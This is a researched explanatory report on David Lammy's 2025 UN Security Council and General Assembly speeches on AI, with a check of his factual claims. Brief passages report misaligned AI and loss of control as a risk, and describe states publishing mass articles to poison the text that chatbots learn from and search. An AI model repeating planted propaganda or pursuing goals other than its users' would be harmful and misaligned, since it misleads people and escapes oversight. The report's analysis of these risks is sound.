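# David Lammy at the United Nations on AI, peace and security

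## Who is David Lammy, and how did AI come before the Security Council?

David Lammy is a British Labour politician who, as Deputy Prime Minister, spoke about artificial intelligence twice at the United Nations in September 2025. On 24 September he addressed a meeting on AI at the Security Council, the UN body of fifteen states responsible for international peace and security. The next day he gave Britain's yearly speech to the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. Britain had been the first to put AI on the Council's agenda, in July 2023, and by the time Lammy spoke, British ministers and diplomats had a fairly settled way of talking about it there.

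### Lammy's offices

Lammy trained as a lawyer, entered Parliament as the member for Tottenham, in north London, in June 2000, and held a series of junior ministerial posts in the last Labour government. His official biography, *The Rt Hon David Lammy MP*, lists him as Foreign Secretary from 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025, and then as Deputy Prime Minister, Justice Secretary and Lord Chancellor (an old office that now goes with the justice ministry) until 20 July 2026. He changed jobs in a cabinet reshuffle, which the Politics.co.uk profile *David Lammy* traces to the departure of the previous Deputy Prime Minister, Angela Rayner, who resigned after an inquiry into her tax affairs. When Lammy spoke in New York, he had been out of the Foreign Office for less than three weeks.

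Lammy lost his posts on the day Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Prime Minister, M and James (2026) reported for Reuters in *UK deputy PM Lammy leaves government*. This does not seem to have been his choice, as the Law Gazette quoted a statement in which he said he "would have been proud to continue serving in Cabinet". Alex Norris took over the justice ministry, and Louise Haigh became First Secretary of State, a title that, according to Basit Mahmood (2026) in *Andy Burnham's cabinet*, includes the deputy's role. Lammy remains MP for Tottenham. As of late November 2026, his official biography listed no ministerial post after July.

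Lammy was justice minister, but he spoke for Britain at the UN as Deputy Prime Minister. That title carries no fixed legal duties, and its holder does whatever the Prime Minister assigns. On 22 September 2025 the government announced in a press release, *UN General Assembly*, that Lammy would lead the British delegation and deliver the national address on Starmer's behalf. In it, Lammy named two priorities for the week, "ending conflict and shaping AI for the common good". Yvette Cooper, the new Foreign Secretary, also went to New York, but her announced agenda covered Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan, migration and violence against women and girls, with no mention of AI. AI therefore seems to have been much more his subject that week than hers.

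### What the two UN bodies can do

The Security Council is the only political body of the UN that can give states orders, which every member must follow under the UN Charter. It can impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and authorise the use of force. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes. On matters of substance, it also fails if any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it.

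In principle these powers could apply to a technology. In 2004, with resolution 1540, the Council obliged all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. By September 2025 it had imposed no similar obligation on AI. The closest it had come was a presidential statement, a text that all fifteen members agree to without a vote and that normally creates no legal duty. Switzerland drafted the statement, and the Council adopted it on 21 October 2024. It covered science and technology in general and committed the Council to considering scientific advances more systematically.

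In the General Assembly, by contrast, every state has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly can discuss almost anything, but it can only recommend what states should do. It also controls the UN's budget and can found new institutions, and much of the UN's work on AI has taken that second route. On 26 August 2025, four weeks before Lammy's speeches, the Assembly settled the terms for two new institutions. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes both in its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will have 40 members, serving in a personal capacity for three years. It will report each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments held alternately in Geneva and New York.

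Lammy spoke once in each body, and neither speech legally bound anyone else. His Council speech came in an open debate, a meeting at which states outside the Council may also speak. Many do. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's deputy foreign minister remarked in his speech that the debate was on its third day. Lammy's Assembly speech was part of the general debate, a round of national speeches held each September with little actual debate. In both settings, speakers present their governments' views, and nobody votes on their statements. A state can bind itself under international law by a public promise, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had done through its declarations about nuclear tests. But the promise has to be specific and the state has to intend a legal commitment, so a general call for cooperation does not qualify.

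### AI reaches the Council, 2023

The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and each president can choose the subject of a showpiece meeting. Britain held the presidency in July 2023 and chose AI. James Cleverly, Foreign Secretary in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, chaired the meeting on 18 July. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed the expected briefers: UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, thanked Britain for convening the Council's first debate on AI. Two years later, Lammy reminded the Council of this near the start of his speech, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*.

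In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Cleverly explained why AI was the Council's business, mainly by discussing weapons and war. He said AI could "enhance or disrupt global strategic stability", meaning the balance that keeps major powers from attacking one another, and that it raised the question of who is accountable for lethal decisions on the battlefield. It could help states or armed groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, but could also help to stop them, and it was already changing the speed and scale of disinformation. He then set out four principles, under which AI should be open (supporting freedom and democracy), responsible (consistent with the rule of law and human rights), secure (safe and predictable by design) and resilient (trusted by the public, with critical systems protected).

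Cleverly wanted almost all of this work done outside the Security Council. He named the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and several other organisations as partners, and announced that Britain would host the first major world summit on AI safety that autumn. He did not ask the Council for a decision or a new procedure.

Two months later, on 18 September 2023, Cleverly used an AI event at the General Assembly to announce a programme for building AI skills and computing power in Africa, according to Computer Weekly's *UK wants international collaboration on AI for development*. On 22 September, Oliver Dowden made AI the main theme of Britain's national address to the Assembly. He is the closest precedent for Lammy because he too was Deputy Prime Minister and spoke about AI from the same podium.

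Dowden was much more alarmed than Cleverly had been. He warned that many people thought the creators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, did not know how it worked. UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* records his three sources of danger as "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives", meaning people using AI to do harm, accidents, and systems pursuing something other than what people wanted from them. He also raised the possible loss of control over AI systems and described a race already running between companies and between countries. Like Cleverly, he presented the coming British summit as the remedy.

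That summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two British-backed sources of evidence on AI risk date from around then, and they are easy to confuse. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a British government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. The International AI Safety Report is a review of published evidence by independent experts from many countries, who do not test models for it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and its secretariat is in Britain.

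The Council's members returned to AI in December 2023, when Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an Arria-formula meeting on disinformation and hate speech. These informal meetings, named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992, are outside the Council's official programme and cannot adopt anything. In *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, Mungo Woodifield argued for Britain that AI lets hostile actors spread falsehoods faster and more cheaply, in hundreds of languages, and that this mattered all the more with billions of people due to vote in 2024. He restated Cleverly's four principles but did not mention Dowden's worries about misalignment and loss of control, which may only reflect the narrower topic.

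### Lammy as Foreign Secretary, 2024 to 2025

Labour took office in July 2024. That September, governments at the UN's Summit of the Future adopted a wide-ranging Pact with a Global Digital Compact annexed to it. In the Compact, they first agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The summit was an obvious place for a Foreign Secretary to talk about AI. Lammy's speech *A reformed multilateral system for peace and prosperity* covered conflict, climate and development. It mentioned technology once, in half a sentence on development policy, and did not mention AI. Other speakers in New York that month did. Just Security noted that Guterres called AI one of two existential threats, alongside the climate crisis, and that US President Joe Biden warned of its "profound risks".

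Lammy quite possibly mentioned AI in passing elsewhere at the UN during his fourteen months as Foreign Secretary, and one speech cannot rule that out. He spoke in the Council on Ukraine and Sudan, for example, and in the Assembly on drug-resistant infections, and there were also side events. But when the Council discussed AI, diplomats, not Lammy, spoke for Britain.

Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador to the UN, spoke first, at a 2024 Council meeting on scientific developments. She listed AI alongside neurotechnology, engineering biology and quantum computing. In *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress...*, she said that states and armed groups were already using AI to spread disinformation at scale. She also went further than Cleverly had on the Council's role, arguing that it should promote national, regional and international governance of technologies with both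 civilian and military uses, and build scientific analysis into the reports and briefings it already receives.

The Council held its second formal meeting on AI on 19 December 2024, with US Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair. The United Nations billed it as a ministerial-level briefing, and Britain sent its deputy ambassador, James Kariuki. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki mentioned the risks in one sentence and then described what AI could do for early warning, emergency planning and peacekeeping. He said Britain was writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping, at the request of the UN's peace operations department, and had put £58 million into AI research laboratories in six African countries.

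Kariuki welcomed two existing efforts on military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use for any purpose from logistics to targeting. These were the summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had started in 2023, and a US-led political declaration. He closed with a line about seizing the opportunities and grasping the challenges "decisively and optimistically", taken almost word for word from the speech Cleverly gave in July 2023, before the change of government.

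Greece, France and South Korea organised the next informal meeting, on 4 April 2025, where there was more disagreement. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, a researcher from the UN's disarmament institute suggested that the Council hold a yearly session to assess AI's progress. The American representative warned that restricting AI development "would paralyze one of the most promising technologies seen in generations". Algeria, speaking after Britain, wanted a binding framework on military uses of AI.

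The British speaker spoke straight after the American. He mentioned the peacekeeping paper again, said Britain was proud of its part in commissioning the International AI Safety Report, described British support for a method of monitoring hate speech online, and asked that cybersecurity be a core requirement throughout the life of any AI system. He added that new initiatives should complement what already existed. He did not take up the idea of a yearly session or respond to the warning.

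Lammy later claimed a stronger interest in technology than his UN record suggests. In *Deputy Prime Minister speech at the OpenAI Frontiers Conference*, from October 2025, he said technology had been "at the heart of my approach" as Foreign Secretary. Two of his examples, a better data science team and a taskforce on hybrid threats, concern how the Foreign Office does its work. For the third, he recalled a speech in Singapore in July 2025 in which he called AI a paradigm shift in power that would reshape geopolitics and decide which countries have influence. He was looking back in front of an AI company's guests, so he probably polished the account. Still, the Singapore speech came two months before New York, which suggests that his interest in AI as a matter of world politics predates his job as Deputy Prime Minister.

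### The South Korean open debate

South Korea held the Council presidency in September 2025 and made a debate on AI its main event. It was the Council's third formal meeting on the subject and, according to the Turkish minister, its first open debate. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written the day before, lists President Lee Jae Myung as chair and Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, as briefers.

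Members broadly agreed that AI could help peacekeeping and conflict prevention and could do damage if misused, but they disagreed about whether the Council should deal with it. Some thought the Council had to keep up with new technology because it is responsible for peace. Others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums, chiefly the group of government experts that has discussed autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action) under an arms treaty since 2016. Russia in particular did not want the Council to pre-empt that group.

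In its concept note, the paper a Council president circulates to steer a meeting, South Korea asked speakers which risks from the misuse of AI were most immediate and how the Council could address them "through its tools and mandates". British speakers had mostly not addressed the second question since 2023, though Woodward's remarks on governance and scientific advice had come closest to answering it.

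## What did Lammy say about AI at the UN in September 2025?

On 24 September Lammy gave a speech of fewer than 450 words to the Security Council, describing both the promise and the dangers of AI and asking in very general terms for safeguards on its military use. The next day he delivered Britain's address to the General Assembly. More than half of it was about AI, mainly growth, medicine and sharing the benefits. He proposed no treaty, new institution or testing scheme in either speech.

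### The Security Council speech

Lammy began by saying that AI's capabilities had grown "exponentially" since Britain first raised the subject in the Council. Anyone with a smartphone, whether diplomat or terrorist, now carried more expertise in maths, translation and diagnosis than almost any human expert, he said. He said superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, was "on the horizon", and described it as able to operate, coordinate and act "on our behalf". That description assumes superintelligence would do what people wanted. Bengio had just told the same meeting that scientists cannot yet guarantee this.

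Lammy then named three uses of AI in peacekeeping: logistics, sentiment analysis and early warning. He gave no examples, but other speakers did. Slovenia's president said AI could plan routes for UN missions and combine scattered reports into one picture, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). For instance, a mission that supplies remote bases by road might divert a convoy because software had combined flood data with reports of an ambush.

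Sentiment analysis software estimates from text or speech whether people are angry, afraid or supportive. Peacekeepers could run it on local radio and social media, and might notice a rumour turning a town against them before a crowd reached their base. A government could also use it to find its critics.

An early-warning system looks for patterns that have preceded violence, such as food prices jumping while families leave their villages and threats against one ethnic group rise. When the pattern returns, the system alerts the mission, which can send a patrol or a mediator. Guterres had told the Council in December 2024 that AI could "soon" spot unrest before violence erupts, according to a United Nations transcript, so he was describing a near prospect, not an existing tool. Even a good alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and people learn to ignore a system that gives many false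 alarms.

On armed conflict, Lammy warned of chemical and biological weapons that would be both "ultra novel" and "ultra accessible to malign actors". A novel agent might get past detectors and treatments designed for known ones. Accessibility is a separate worry because it affects who can make a weapon at all. A group that has a recipe but cannot get it to work might ask a chatbot to find the mistake, where it would once have needed a trained scientist.

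Lammy also warned of "rampant distortion and disinformation". Guterres warned the Council more specifically about fabricated audio and video aimed at peace talks, aid and elections. Suppose that, on the night before a ceasefire is due to be signed, someone releases a fake recording of a negotiator ordering an attack. The talks could collapse before anyone shows that the recording is false.

Under the heading of shared security, Lammy listed miscalculation, unintended escalation and chatbots "stirring conflict". A hypothetical case shows how the first two could happen. Software monitoring a border classifies a neighbour's military exercise as preparation for an attack. The commander has minutes to decide and moves missiles out of storage as a precaution. The neighbour's software then reports the missiles as preparation for a strike, and its forces respond in turn. The first misreading is a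 miscalculation, and the responses that follow are an escalation neither side intended.

Pakistan's defence minister came closest to describing this in the debate. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity*, he said that autonomous munitions had featured in his country's recent conflict with India, and that AI shortens decision time, leaving less time for diplomacy. Lammy did not name a weapon or a conflict.

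He did not explain the remark about chatbots either. Unlike ordinary propaganda, a chatbot can talk to each person separately and adapt to their answers. It could give a man who has lost a relative one reason after another to blame the neighbouring community.

### Energy and resilience

Lammy next said that AI's mixture of promise and difficulty was clearest in climate. On current trends, he said, AI could add the equivalent of "a new Japan" to the world's electricity consumption, but it could also match power generation to demand by the minute. Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand, and they hold spare capacity in case their forecasts are wrong, so better forecasts of wind and demand would let them hold less.

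The energy passage fits oddly in a speech to the Security Council, because Lammy did not connect it to peace. Guterres had made that connection earlier in the meeting, when he said that AI's demand for energy and water, along with competition for critical minerals, was creating new tensions. Lammy also addressed the UN's Climate Summit, which IISD (2025) dates to the same day. *COP30 must be a turning point that accelerates action* (Lammy, 2025) does not mention AI. The energy passage therefore looks more like an illustration of AI's two sides than climate policy.

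He then told the Council that there was "only one way forward", which was resilience. By this he meant learning to use AI tools and "embedding them safely in society". A resilient hospital, for example, could keep treating patients when its AI system failed, and resilient election officials could quickly check a suspicious recording. This approach assumes that AI will spread and focuses on coping with it.

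Lammy probably did not mean "only one way forward" literally. That would rule out slowing AI down or banning particular uses, and would be hard to reconcile with the guardrails he had asked for a minute earlier. Still, resilience was the only general strategy he offered, and most of it is work that countries do at home.

### What he asked of the UN and what he reported about Britain

Lammy tied all his requests to Guterres's new report on military AI. Guterres told the meeting that the report followed a December 2024 Assembly resolution and recommended that states begin "a dedicated and inclusive process" on the issue. Lammy welcomed the report as an opportunity to reach a shared understanding, build "new safeguards and guardrails", and reaffirm international law as "the bedrock of responsible ...". He did not say whether Britain supported the recommended process.

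"Safeguards and guardrails" could cover a rule that a person must approve every strike, checks on software before armies use it, or a hotline between governments. Lammy did not say which measures he wanted or who should create them.

His request about international law was somewhat more definite. The law of war already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Reaffirming this law for AI means saying that these duties still apply when software helps to pick the target. This adds no new duty, but it could matter if a government argued that the existing rules did not fit AI.

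He addressed these requests to "us", meaning states in general, and did not ask the Council for a decision. He had been no more specific two days earlier, when he said in the UK government press release about the week that the UN "must help ensure" AI served humanity and freedom.

The rest of his policy remarks were about Britain. He cited the AI Security Institute, which he said had more dedicated researchers than anywhere else in the world, and Britain's part in the International AI Safety Report. He said Britain was committed to using AI "safely, legally, and ethically". He announced no funding and did not offer other states the institute's help.

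### The General Assembly speech

In *The United Kingdom does not stand up for one nation’s rights*, Lammy began with a message from King Charles for the UN's eightieth anniversary, then discussed Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan. He spent the rest of the speech on AI and related British programmes.

Lammy compared the internet, smartphones and "super-powerful AI" with the first iron bridges and railways of the Industrial Revolution. He said that "our leading scientists", whom he did not name, thought the change would be like that revolution "compressed into a decade". The speed matters because industrialisation took generations, which gave countries time to develop factory laws, trade unions and public health systems. A similar change within ten years would leave far less time for that. Lammy called it a "moment of truth" for institutions, but did not say which of them would have to change, or how.

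Most of Lammy's examples were of AI's benefits. He spoke of software that spots fraud as it happens, an AI stethoscope from Imperial College that detects heart conditions, faster breast-cancer diagnosis in the National Health Service, and research tools that find new drug combinations. Looking further ahead, he imagined fusion power and quantum computing supporting stronger AI, which would in turn produce more advanced biotechnology. "We must run towards it, with hope", he said.

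Lammy argued that the gains from AI were concentrated for now and that, without a common effort, the world risked "ever deeper inequality". His main request was for countries to invest and form partnerships to share the benefits. He set no target and did not say who should pay.

As examples of how Britain was already doing this, Lammy cited its work with ten African partners under its AI for Development programme; Vinsighte, a British-funded start-up whose app helps thousands of blind Nigerian students to read and learn; and OpenBind, a British project that is building a large dataset for drug discovery. He also included the AI Security Institute, which he had described to the Council the day before as part of Britain's work on resilience. This example is more surprising, because testing AI models for dangers does not obviously spread their benefits, although other countries can learn from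 the results the institute publishes.

Lammy also warned of dangers, chiefly repression, disinformation and crime. Most specifically, he accused authoritarian states, "notably Russia", of manipulating large language models so that chatbots repeated their propaganda. These models learn from text, much of it from the web, and many chatbots also search the web while they answer. A state can therefore publish many similar articles in the hope that the systems will absorb them, even if few people read them. Someone who asks an American chatbot about the war in Ukraine might then receive a Russian claim without knowing where it came from. Lammy also said that gangs were using AI to deceive victims "on an unprecedented scale".

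Near the end he praised Guterres for championing the Global Digital Compact, commended the Scientific Panel because it would provide "evidence-based assessments to all", and welcomed the Global Dialogue. He did not say what the Panel or the Dialogue should work on first, or offer either of them money or staff.

### Progressive realism

Lammy presented this support for the UN's new bodies as an example of "progressive realism", his name for his approach to foreign policy. In the Assembly he described it as "patiently advancing progress through pragmatism and persistence". He had defined it more fully while in opposition, in a speech to the Fabian Society, a Labour-affiliated think tank. The Atlantic Council dates the speech to 20 January 2024. In *Progressive realism*, Lammy (2024) said the policy was progressive because it rested on equality, the rule of law and internationalism, and realist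 because it sought practical progress "with the world as it is, not as we wish it to be".

Lammy associated realism and progress with two former Labour Foreign Secretaries: realism with Ernest Bevin, who helped to create NATO and wanted a British nuclear bomb, and progress with Robin Cook, who tried to give foreign policy an ethical dimension. Much of Lammy's realism in 2024 concerned military threats and deterrence, but in the AI passage of 2025 it mostly meant patience.

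Lammy's progressive realism had critics well before he applied it to AI. Roussinos (2024) argued in UnHerd that its progressive parts were unrealistic and that its realist parts undermined the progressive ones. Wright (2024), who had done much to popularise the term, objected to Lammy's version in *Real Progressive Realism*. Duck of Minerva's *The Contradictions of “Progressive Realism,” and How to Overcome Them* found a mismatch between the doctrine's means and ends.

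They were writing about foreign policy in general, but the last complaint applies quite well to AI. Governments could agree on the Panel and the Dialogue partly because neither can compel anyone, so supporting them is realistic. It is less clear how much progress they can bring. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House called the new bodies "a symbolic triumph" but expected them to be "mostly powerless" in practice.

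### Two emphases, and a common summary

Lammy spoke to the Council about superintelligence, new weapons and accidental escalation, but mentioned none of them in the Assembly the next day. He mentioned biology as a source of weapons in the Council and as a source of cures in the Assembly. He used the noun "promise" three times in the Council and nine times in the Assembly. He discussed the safeguards and the link between AI and international law only in the Council, while sharing the benefits was a theme only in the Assembly.

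The two audiences probably explain most of the contrast between the speeches. The Council deals with threats to peace, while most of the Assembly's members are developing countries with good reason to ask what AI will do for them. Lammy ended both speeches, however, by saying he believed states could succeed together.

Summaries of the British position that week often say that Lammy called for international norms, safety testing and responsible military use. The last of these claims is the best supported. He spoke of "responsible use" directly after welcoming the report on military AI, and said that it should be based on international law. But he did not say what responsible use would require of an army, and he did not mention autonomous weapons or human control. Human control had become the British government's main message by the time of *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's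 Office, 2026).

"International norms" is a fair but loose paraphrase. Lammy did not use the word "norms", but new safeguards agreed among states would be norms of a kind. The only law he mentioned already exists, so it would be wrong to conclude that he wanted new law.

Lammy did not call for safety testing in either speech. The idea that he did may come from his references to the AI Security Institute, which tests models. But he described the institute by the number of its researchers, and did not ask other governments to set up something similar or ask companies to submit their models to it.

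### Coverage and reception

The Associated Press report on the Council debate covered both sides of Lammy's speech, but with some errors. In the version Newsday carried, he says that AI analysis holds promise "for peace", and the reporter then credits AI with an ability "to keep" accurate logistics and early warning. Lammy's word was "peacekeeping", which somebody seems to have heard as two words. The error turned a limited claim about UN missions into a broad one about peace. The report also listed miscalculation and escalation as his "challenges for armed conflict", a phrase he had used to introduce weapons and disinformation. It left out the weapons.

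The Star ran the agency's story under a balanced headline, *AI's double-edged sword* (2025). Min's (2025) reworked version for Euronews, *UN leaders are concerned about AI’s potential harms*, kept what Lammy said about AI's promise for peace but none of his warnings, so he comes across as an enthusiast.

The United Nations press summary covered Lammy's remarks in two sentences, on the "technological frontier" and on resilience, and left out the dangers he described and the requests he made. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reported only his remarks on resilience. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, noted Britain's remarks on early warning and data analysis.

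In *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, an article in Arms Control Today, Klare (2025) by contrast made Lammy sound firmer than he was. Klare listed him among speakers who wanted "formal measures" to control military AI. New safeguards might well be formal, but Lammy did not say that they should be.

Coverage of the Assembly speech was mostly about Gaza. Luck's *David Lammy describes situation in Gaza as 'indefensible' in United Nations address* and Jewish News' *Lammy tells United Nations ‘indefensible’ conflict in Gaza must end now*, both British reports, led with it, which is unsurprising because Britain had recognised a Palestinian state only days before.

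UN staff took more interest in the AI passage. The text accompanying the UN's *UNGA80 / UNITED KINGDOM* (2025), a video package for broadcasters, opens with his line that only cooperation could set AI on the right course. The longer written summary in the UN's *Palestinian Authority ‘Ready to Work’ with All Partners to Implement Peace Plan* covers the Industrial Revolution, fraud, Russian propaganda and scams. It omits his call to share the benefits and his welcome for the UN's own Panel and Dialogue, the parts of the speech most directly concerned with what the UN should do.

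Commentators seem to have written very little about the AI passages in either speech, where Lammy made few proposals for them to debate.

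## Were his factual claims about AI correct?

Lammy was often wrong about how advanced AI already was, though he was mostly right about its direction. He said smartphone owners had expertise that their phones could not reliably provide, and his comparison with Japan mistook a total for an increase. Some evidence supports each of his warnings about weapons, Russian propaganda and escalation, but less than he implied.

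### Expertise on a smartphone

Lammy told the Council that everyone now carried "superhuman expertise" in mathematics, translation and diagnosis. In mathematics, this was not true of the models people had on their phones in September 2025. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. But OpenAI had not released its model, and Google gave its subscribers a weaker version. When the MathArena project tested publicly available models on the same problems, the best scored about 31%, too low for a bronze medal.

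AI has since helped with mathematics far harder than school contest problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Lammy's claim about mathematics is therefore much easier to defend now. Still, Alpöge guided the approach, and most smartphone owners would not know how to begin such a proof.

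Lammy was right about the breadth of AI translation, since no human translator works in a hundred languages, but its quality depends on the language. According to the United Nations transcript, Yejin Choi told the Council that leading models underperform in many languages other than English.

The best evidence is on diagnosis, and it shows a large gap between how well models perform alone and how well people perform when using them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9%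 of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

Much of the models' knowledge was lost in conversations with users. The models failed to mention a relevant condition in 27% to 34% of the chats, often because users had left out important symptoms. Users then failed to pick the right suggestion from those they received. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

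The team had circulated these results in 2025, so the evidence against Lammy's claim was available when he spoke. But the models they tested were already ageing, and companies have worked on the problem since. OpenAI says current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely than the earlier version to ask a follow-up question, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One of the researchers replied, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that studies of newer models point to the same difficulties.

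The strongest evidence for Lammy's claims comes from Google. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five AI agents, which discussed their real symptoms and listed possible diagnoses. In 517 cases where the user reported a clinician's diagnosis, the AI's odds of listing that diagnosis were about 2.5 times those of doctors who read the same conversation. The comparison is rather unfair to the doctors, who could not examine the patient or ask their own questions. The four agents set up to draw out more information were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do.

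Other recent results are less encouraging:

- *MedRoundsQA* (2026) compared models with resident physicians on 60 difficult cases, using a simulated patient. The physicians got 48% right and the models 27%.
- *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five models from early 2026 judged the urgency of a case. They were right 63.6% of the time when they had to pick a letter and 70.1% when they could answer naturally, so part of the apparent failure comes from the test.
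- *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations in four countries, including India and Nigeria. In each country, between 51.6% and 61.7% of users received at least one high-risk answer.

Lammy's claim that AI was "better at diagnosis" than almost any expert was therefore wrong for ordinary users in 2025 and remains doubtful. An AI that interviews people properly can probably beat a doctor reading the same transcript, but that is a much weaker claim.

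### Superintelligence "on the horizon"

Lammy's claim that superintelligence is on the horizon is hard to prove wrong, because "on the horizon" could mean five years or fifty. Bengio gave the Council a more definite estimate. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that if past trends continued, some AIs could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, "maybe 10 years", though he added that he had no crystal ball. Superintelligence would require more than surpassing most people at most cognitive tasks.

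Many experts expected a longer wait. In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Lammy's phrase is consistent with either date, but a listener would probably have taken it to mean sooner than 2047.

Progress since then has favoured the shorter estimates. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, a month after the speech, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is a very large rise in thirteen months, though the model still fell short of the professional on most projects. Lammy stated a forecast as fact, but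 the forecast was defensible in 2025 and looks stronger now.

### A new Japan

Lammy gave no source or date for his claim that AI could add "a new Japan" to world electricity consumption, but the comparison almost certainly comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy forecasts. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024, and noted that the 2030 figure was slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption.

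Lammy changed this comparison in two ways. He spoke of added electricity use, whereas the IEA compared Japan's use with the total for data centres in 2030, including the 415 TWh they were already using. He also attributed the increase to AI, whereas the IEA counted all data centres, which also store emails and stream films.

Both changes affect the comparison with Japan. Japan's economy ministry, METI, puts national demand at about 900 TWh. The projected increase for all data centres, from 415 to 945 TWh, is 530 TWh, or 59% of Japan's demand. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* attributes almost half of the increase to accelerated servers, the specialised machines that mostly run AI, and about 20% to conventional servers. The remaining 30% or so goes on cooling, storage and other shared equipment. If AI takes five-sevenths of that, in line with its share of the increase from servers, it accounts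 for around 380 TWh in total, or 42% of Japan's demand.

The newer figures do not support the claim either. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects that data centre electricity use will grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Jones, 2026) reports the agency's projection that use by AI-focused centres alone will triple to 465 TWh, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025 and an increase of 310 TWh.

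| Quantity | TWh | Compared with Japan (900 TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, total in 2030 (2025 projection) | 945 | 105% |
| All data centres, increase from 2024 to 2030 (2025 projection) | 530 | 59% |
| All data centres, increase from 2025 to 2030 (2026 projection) | 465 | 52% |
| AI-focused centres, total in 2030 (2026 projection) | 465 | 52% |
| AI-focused centres, increase from 2025 to 2030 (2026 projection) | 310 | 34% |

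Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the total for 2030 slightly higher, at about 1,000 TWh. The forecast has changed little despite booming investment. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, attributes this to bottlenecks in the supply of energy equipment and technology, with long waits for gas turbines, transformers and grid connections.

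Lammy could still be right in the 2030s. In the IEA's fastest-growth case from 2025, data centres use about 1,700 TWh in 2035, nearly 1,300 TWh more than in 2024. AI alone might then add roughly as much electricity demand as Japan has. But the agency's central projection for 2035 was 1,200 TWh. On 2025 trends, his estimate of what AI would add by 2030 was two to three times too high.

His claim that AI could also save energy was better supported. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies and governments overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is about 3,600 TWh, several times what data centres will use, although it covers all forms of energy, not just electricity. In its 2025 report, the IEA thought people had exaggerated both the fear that AI would speed up climate change and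 the hope that it would solve the problem alone.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Lammy warned that weapons would be both "ultra novel" and "ultra accessible", and the evidence for these two claims differs. Designing a new agent is usually harder than making a known one.

By September 2025 there were good reasons to worry about known agents. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model had scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic in May and OpenAI in July had released models with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. At the Council meeting, Bengio said AI could lower the barriers to developing both kinds of weapon.

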